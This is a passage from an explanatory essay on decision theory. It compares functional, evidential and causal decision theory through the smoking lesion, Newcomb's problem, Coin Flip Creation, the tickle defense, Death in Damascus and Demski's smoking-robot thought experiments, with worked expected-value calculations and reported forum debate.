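The natural way to handle chance is to condition on the algorithm's output. But the algorithm has only one actual output, so this brings back the zero-probability objection to EDT, as Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge. Their objection to conditioning on acts that the agent won't take is therefore not yet a reason to prefer their own theory.

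### Why the lesion differs from the predictor

Yudkowsky and Soares developed the idea into functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that leads to the best result, counting everything that depends on that procedure. They call this dependence subjunctive, and it is broader than causation. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Similarly, a predictor with an accurate model of an agent will reach the same answer as the agent.

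In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast and the agent's act both depend on the agent's decision procedure. So when an FDT agent considers taking both boxes, it supposes that the predictor probably left the opaque box empty. Its expected values are the same as under EDT, so it takes only the opaque box.

A lesion does not model anyone's reasoning. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the problem, smoking is worth $1,000 and survival $1 million. Cancer kills 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. The lesion makes the agent like smoking, but the agent cannot tell which preferences it has. Let p be the chance that it has the lesion, and q the chance that it would smoke without one. An agent with the lesion makes this comparison:

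smoking: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

abstaining: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The $10,000 is the expected value of a 1% chance of survival, and the $990,000 is that of a 99% chance. Changing the procedure's output does not change p, the probability that the agent has the lesion, so smoking is better by p × $1,000. The $1,000 is multiplied by p because the procedure under evaluation controls the act only if the agent has the lesion.

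As Isaacs and Levinstein explain, FDT uses the same formula for expected utility as CDT but counts more things as under the agent's influence. It therefore recommends one box without treating the choice as evidence of what the box contains. This answers Gibbard and Harper's claim that the two problems have the same structure. But the answer depends on the modeler supplying a graph with an arrow from the procedure to the forecast and none from the procedure to the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out such dependencies from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* still found it unclear what logical counterfactuals are based on.

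Yudkowsky and Soares present smoking and taking one box as an advantage of their theory, yet they call the smoking-lesion problem "badly confused". It requires agents that don't know their own desires, and it gives the EDT agent false statistics, because nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke. They recommend that philosophers drop the problem and use cases like XOR Blackmail.

FDT also has a drawback that the lesion problem doesn't reveal. Suppose a blackmailer sends letters only to people he expects to pay, demanding $1,000 and threatening $1 million in damage, but wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers. Refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses. It refuses even after receiving a letter, when it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost it $1 million. In a critical review of FDT, the philosopher Wolfgang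 Schwarz says decision theorists usually hold that an irrational agent can be better off in such situations. On that view, the lower average cost of refusing doesn't make it rational to refuse once the letter has arrived.

### The Coin Flip Creation problem

Other critics think FDT gets the medical cases wrong. In *Did EDT get it right all along?*, Johannes Treutlein (2017) argues that abstaining is correct in these cases as long as the agent's act still gives it evidence about the hidden condition. Treutlein designed the Coin Flip Creation problem to make this intuitive.

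A perfectly reliable being called Omega offers an agent the two boxes from Newcomb's problem and says that it created the agent after flipping a coin. If the coin landed heads, Omega put $1 million in the opaque box and made an agent that would take only that box. If it landed tails, Omega left the opaque box empty and made an agent that would take both. The coin corresponds to the lesion because it influences both the choice and the money without predicting anything. Every agent that takes one box gets $1 million, and every agent that takes both gets $1,000. EDT recommends taking one box. CDT recommends taking both, and Treutlein expects theories based on logical counterfactuals to do the same.

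In a second version, Omega also simulates the agent's decision before filling the box. Treutlein thinks UDT would now probably recommend taking one box, and finds it odd that the right choice should change when the relationship between choices and payoffs is exactly as before.

The natural objection is that the agent has no choice. Treutlein answers that physics determines everyone's choices, both here and in Newcomb's problem, and that people still have to deliberate. A commenter replied with a story about three teachers, one for each kind of theory. Omega creates six children, three after heads and three after tails, and each teacher raises one of each. Whatever they learn, one of each teacher's pupils takes one box and gets rich, while the other takes both and does not. So the evidential teacher cannot take credit for the rich pupil. Treutlein responded that Omega might work through the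 children's beliefs, making sure that those born after tails never find EDT convincing. That would remove the conflict between a child's intentions and actions, but the theory a child accepts would still result from the coin toss and could not change the child's prospects.

Another commenter pointed out that Omega could not put an agent that always takes one box into the tails version, and distrusted any problem that excludes some decision procedures. The forum post *No, EDT did not get it right all along* (2022) goes further and says that this isn't a proper decision problem. In Newcomb's problem, we can ask which procedure we would like to run, because the predictor responds to it, but here the coin has already settled which procedure the agent runs.

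A commenter also objected that, if Treutlein were right, patients should choose treatments by correlations that come from a common cause rather than by what the treatments do. The commenter asked for evidence that choosing this way would benefit patients in cases without Omega.

The commenters also disagreed about what the newer theories recommend. One, who had worked on UDT for years, thought a self-interested UDT agent would take one box, because it can prove from the setup that it will find the money if it does. Treutlein suspected that an agent reasoning this way would behave much like one following a form of EDT. Another commenter said that FDT recommends taking both boxes and is right to, because an agent born after tails can get only the $1,000 anyway.

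In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, the philosopher Boris Kment accepts that similar cases, described by Arif Ahmed, support EDT, while Newcomb's problem supports CDT. He proposes a new theory to fit both.

In Treutlein's version of the problem, no rule changes what any agent does, so a designer can't use it to decide which rule to install. Treutlein grants that it has no direct bearing on that question. The rule would affect what agents do if the problem were changed slightly, so that the coin fixed the choices of only half the agents, the rest followed the designer's rule, and no agent could tell which group it was in.

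If the designer's rule is to take one box, then out of 100 agents, 75 take one box and 50 of those find the million. The other 25 take both, and none of them finds it. EDT therefore values taking one box at about $667,000 and taking both at $1,000. But if the designer had told the agents to take both, the contents of every opaque box would have been the same and each of the 50 free agents would have gained $1,000, raising the average payoff by $500. EDT would still recommend one box in that population, because all 25 agents that take one box find the million and only 25 of the 75 that take both do.

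This version avoids Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint about false statistics because the EDT agent's probabilities are accurate under either rule. Following EDT still leads the designer to the worse option, but only because the agents cannot tell whether their own rule is making the choice.

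## The case that self-knowledge removes the problem: the tickle defense

The philosopher Ellery Eells developed the tickle defense in the early 1980s. He argued that a self-aware agent already knows the bad news it would learn from petting the kitten. Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, calls this the standard response to the smoking lesion and notes that Arif Ahmed, a prominent defender of EDT, endorses it.

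### Noticing the urge

According to the tickle defense, the parasite most likely causes petting by giving the agent an urge to pet the kitten. The agent can notice this urge before deciding what to do, and the urge is already a sign of infection. If infection affects petting only through the urge, then the urge screens off petting from infection, meaning that among agents with the same urge, those that pet are infected no more often than those that abstain.

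Suppose that half of all agents are infected, and that 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy ones feel the urge. An agent that feels it is then 80% likely to be infected, whatever it goes on to do. Its expected utilities under EDT are

petting: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

abstaining: 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 0 = −8

The agent therefore pets the kitten. The earlier calculation gave abstaining a value of −2 because most agents that abstain are healthy, but an agent with the urge can't become healthy by abstaining.

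The same thing shows up in records of other agents. In the following invented population of 100, the urge usually, but not always, leads to petting.

| | Agents | Infected | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge, pets | 45 | 36 | −7 |
| Urge, abstains | 5 | 4 | −8 |
| No urge, pets | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| No urge, abstains | 45 | 9 | −2 |

Petting is better by 1 both among agents with the urge and among those without it. But if we ignore the urge, agents that pet average −6.4 and those that abstain average −2.6. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

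An agent that learns from experience by doing whatever has worked well in the past ends up following EDT, as Oesterheld (2018) showed in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*. From the data in the table above, such an agent would learn to avoid kittens if its records left out the urge, and to pet them if its records included the urge.

### Eells's argument

Some hidden conditions might influence an agent without producing any feeling it could notice. Eells argued that a rational agent doesn't need such a feeling, because its beliefs and desires determine what it does, so a hidden condition can change its choice only by changing them. Philosophers call a full description of these beliefs and desires a metatickle.

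Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the steps. Let T be the metatickle, C the infection and A the act of petting. If the infection works only through beliefs and desires, then once these are known, it makes no difference to the probability of petting:

P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C)

Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so petting also makes no difference to the probability of infection:

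P(C | T, A) = P(C | T, not A)

An agent that knows T therefore uses the same probability of infection for both acts. Its evidential calculation is then the same as the causal one, so it pets the kitten.

This argument works only if the agent knows its own beliefs and desires and the hidden condition does not affect how the agent reasons. Eells thought a rational agent could assume the second requirement was met, because the agent's training and genetic make-up would influence its rationality far more than the hidden condition would.

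That assumption is reasonable for a fondness for cats, but a designer of artificial agents would have to check it. If the space probe's damaged memory chip raises the value that its software assigns to a maneuver, the probe can read that value and draw its conclusions before choosing. If the damage instead changes the command after the software has finished its calculation, the probe's beliefs and desires are the same as a healthy probe's, so it can't detect the damage by inspecting them. The forum discussion *The Smoking Lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* includes a stronger objection to cases where the lesion interferes with reasoning. The agent may be unable to carry out some of the strategies being compared, so the question of what to do may be ill-defined.

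### How much self-knowledge is enough?

The agent does not need to know itself perfectly. For an agent with no self-knowledge, the rise in the probability of infection was 0.6, above Altair's threshold of 0.1 for the kitten. Noticing a vague urge might cut the rise to 0.05, which would be low enough.

The tickle defense requires nearly perfect self-knowledge when the stakes are higher. In the LessWrong version, the harm is 10,000 times as large as the pleasure, so a rise in probability of a hundredth of a percentage point would stop the agent from petting the kitten. An agent will therefore leave the kitten alone if it even slightly suspects that the parasite influences it in a way the agent can't detect.

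For Newcomb's problem the threshold is $1,000 ÷ $1,000,000, or 0.001. An agent that knows itself well enough to push the correlation below this takes both boxes. Eells considered that a success, because he wanted EDT to agree with CDT. It is a serious drawback for anyone who wants an agent to take one box, because the defense corrects EDT's answer about the kitten by removing the difference between EDT and CDT.

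An EDT agent could still satisfy both intuitions, petting the kitten and taking one box, if its self-knowledge left a small correlation, say 0.01, in each problem. But this depends on the payoffs. With the LessWrong stakes, the same agent would take one box and refuse to pet the kitten.

There is a better reason to treat the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem differently. The urge to smoke exists before the agent starts deliberating, so the agent can notice it before deciding. A good predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts the agent's final decision, which the agent doesn't know until it finishes deliberating. Richard Jeffrey, who founded modern evidential decision theory, argued that the agent should choose by the beliefs it has at the end of deliberation, when it already knows its decision. At that point, taking the second box seems to cost nothing. But if the predictor also foresees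 such last-minute changes of mind, agents that reason this way will find the opaque box empty.

### Thinking until the correlation disappears

Eells and Jeffrey didn't explain in detail how an agent comes to know its own beliefs and desires by thinking. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modeled the process and found that it could get stuck.

In Skyrms's model, the agent keeps an estimate of how likely it is to choose each act. It raises the estimate for whichever act currently looks better, treats the new estimate as evidence about the hidden state, and evaluates the acts again. The correlation between act and state shrinks as the agent becomes sure of what it will do. Skyrms applied the model to Newcomb's problem, but it works the same way in the kitten case.

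Let p be the agent's estimate that it will pet. Suppose that petting raises the probability of infection by 2.4 × p × (1 − p). The rise is 0.6 when the agent is undecided and zero when it is certain either way. An undecided agent sees that abstaining looks better, so p falls. At p = 0.044, the rise in the probability of infection has dropped to 0.1, and the two acts look equally good. If p fell any further, petting would look better and p would go back up, so the agent stays about 96% sure that it will leave the kitten alone. It ends up petting only if it starts out more than about 96% sure of petting. Skyrms wrote that an agent caught like this in Newcomb's problem is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

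Eells replied that an agent under pressure to decide would avoid such indecision. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, objects that EDT does not include a preference for quick decisions, so Eells had in effect proposed a new theory. Huttegger instead drops the assumption that the correlation disappears only when the agent becomes certain of its act. An agent can learn all about its own inclinations and still be undecided. In Huttegger's model, the correlation shrinks as deliberation goes on, whatever the agent currently expects to do. The agent may lean toward one box for a while, but once the correlation is weak enough, taking both looks better from then on. From nearly every starting point, the agent ends up taking both boxes. By the same reasoning, it would pet the kitten.

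Huttegger's model removes Skyrms's obstacle, but it assumes the most contentious part of the tickle defense. Once the correlation is gone, EDT and CDT use the same probabilities and must agree, but whether deliberation can always remove the correlation is an open question. Huttegger doesn't claim that it can, and accepts that the theories still conflict when agents expect not to be fully effective. Khan gives the example of an agent that believes the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does. A parasite whose influence the agent can't detect by introspection would have the same effect.

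Khan also shows that self-knowledge doesn't always make EDT and CDT agree, even when it removes the correlation completely. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death will come for Tereza tomorrow in whichever city he has predicted she will be. She can stay in Damascus or pay 1 unit to flee to Aleppo, and survival is worth 10. Ordinary EDT recommends staying, since she expects Death to find her in either city and staying saves the fare. CDT's recommendation keeps changing, because each time she leans toward one city, the other looks safer. One refined version of CDT settles on fleeing with probability 0.474.

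Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if Tereza stays, and y the probability that he is there if she flees. Staying is worth 10x and fleeing is worth 9 − 10y, so they are equal when x + y = 0.9. Suppose she starts with x = 0.01 and y = 0.99, and deliberation moves the two probabilities toward each other at the same speed. They meet at 0.5, where staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4. She is now certain to stay, which is not the refined causal answer. The way the correlation disappears affects the result in Death in Damascus, where neither act is better in both states, but not in the kitten problem or Newcomb's problem, where one act is.

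### Is the original problem well-posed?

Yudkowsky and Soares's objection that the problem's statistics are false applies whether or not the agents are self-aware. Self-aware EDT agents would all pet the kitten, with or without the urge, while EDT agents with no self-knowledge would all abstain. Neither population would match the stated statistics, in which 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy ones pet the kitten. Demski also considers the smoking lesion ill-posed.

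The LessWrong page *toxoplasmosis dilemma* offers a partial answer. A sophisticated EDT agent may realize that agents like it generally abstain, so abstaining leaves its estimated probability of infection at the base rate. But petting could still be evidence of infection. With the usual figures, abstaining would be worth −5, and the agent would still abstain if petting raised that probability above 0.6.

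Whether self-knowledge removes the problem depends on why an EDT agent would ever pet a kitten against its own conclusion. Random slips are not evidence of infection, so the agent should pet, but slips caused by the parasite are a bad sign. The forum post *Is EDT correct* considers an agent that reaches a conclusion by EDT but sometimes ignores it and acts on impulse. These impulsive acts might be correlated with almost anything, so the post recommends an approach close to FDT, in which the agent treats its reasoning as choosing a conclusion rather than the final act. A parasite that causes only the slips has no influence on the conclusion, so concluding "pet" is not evidence of infection.

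### The smoking robots

Demski repaired the smoking lesion problem by designing agents that cannot use the tickle defense. A factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers get 10 units of utility from smoking, while the others lose 1 because of the expense. A hunter has a list of all the smoke-lovers and destroys all of them, whether or not they smoke. Every robot assigns a utility of −100 to being destroyed.

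The robots don't know which kind they are. Each has one module that holds its beliefs and another that uses those beliefs and the robot's utility function to choose acts. The belief module cannot observe the utility function or how the other module chooses. A smoke-lover therefore chooses according to its love of smoking without knowing that it loves smoking, and can learn this only from its own acts.

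All the robots follow EDT but occasionally pick an act at random, which makes them smoke with some small probability ε even when they see no reason to. A smoke-lover values the two acts as follows:

smoking: 10 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | smokes)

abstaining: −100 × P(smoke-lover | abstains)

It prefers to smoke if smoking raises its probability of being a smoke-lover by less than 0.1. The other robots never prefer to smoke, so they smoke only at the rate ε.

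If smoke-lovers smoked only at the rate ε as well, smoking would reveal nothing and they would all want to smoke. If they all smoked, it would be almost conclusive evidence that the hunter was coming, and they would all want to stop. The stable rate, r, lies where the two values are equal. Nearly all robots abstain, so the probability that an abstaining robot is a smoke-lover stays close to 0.5. The probability for a robot that smokes must therefore be about 0.6:

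r ÷ (r + ε) = 0.6, so r = 1.5ε

For example, with 1,000 robots of each kind and an ε of 1%, about 15 smoke-lovers and 10 of the others smoke, so 60% of the smokers are smoke-lovers.

Nearly all the smoke-lovers therefore give up a pleasure worth 10 units, and the hunter destroys them anyway. They get about −100 each, whereas smoke-lovers that followed CDT would smoke and get about −90. The robot case is a better argument against EDT than the original problem, because its statistics describe how EDT agents behave and a designer who compared whole batches of robots would prefer CDT. Choosing a policy in advance, which solved Evidential Blackmail, doesn't help here, because a robot wouldn't choose better if it knew less.

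Demski admits that this is a bad way to build an agent, but thinks it is neither an unrealistic extrapolation from current AI systems nor a bad model of people's ignorance of their own values. The conclusion may depend on this particular kind of ignorance. If so, designers could avoid the problem by giving agents access to their own utility functions instead of switching to CDT.

### A case against the causal robots

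One commenter answered with a variant in which CDT seems to do worse. The robots no longer care whether they survive. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 units of pleasure, but afterward it falls ill and loses 100 units, unless the hunter destroys it first. The other robots never want to smoke. Since the hunter destroys every smoke-lover, a smoke-lover would gain 10 units by smoking.

An EDT smoke-lover works out that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so if it smokes, it must be one and will never get the illness. A CDT smoke-lover doesn't count its choice as evidence of which kind it is. If it thinks it is equally likely to be either kind, it values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains. It would smoke only if it were already more than 90% sure of being a smoke-lover.

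Another commenter defended CDT by retelling the same problem as a story. A magic sword helps good people do heroic deeds but gives evil people a lifelong itch. Someone who doesn't know whether they are good, and believes that most people are evil, would be sensible to leave the sword alone. A real person might conclude that they are good from a warm feeling at the thought of heroic deeds, but that feeling would be a tickle, which the problem rules out. Given what the CDT agent knows, its caution seems right.

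Demski thought the variant was an excellent example and suggested a rule to combine the strengths of both theories. For each act, the agent would work out what performing it would reveal about which kind of agent it is, then calculate how much better that act is than the alternative, holding that information fixed. The rule makes smoke-lovers smoke in Demski's own problem. The first commenter pointed out, and Demski conceded, that it fails in the variant, where abstaining leaves the agent at most 50% likely to be a smoke-lover. The gain from abstaining is therefore at least 40, against a gain of 10 from smoking.

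The same commenter suspected that the robots' calculation was at fault, not EDT. When a smoke-lover considers the possibility that it is the other kind of robot, it still values smoking at +10, although the other kind would value it at −1. If each robot instead evaluated each possibility with the utility function of that kind of robot, both kinds would do the same calculation and make the same choice, so smoking would not be evidence of a robot's kind. In Demski's original problem, smoking would then be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5 more than abstaining, and robots following either theory would smoke.
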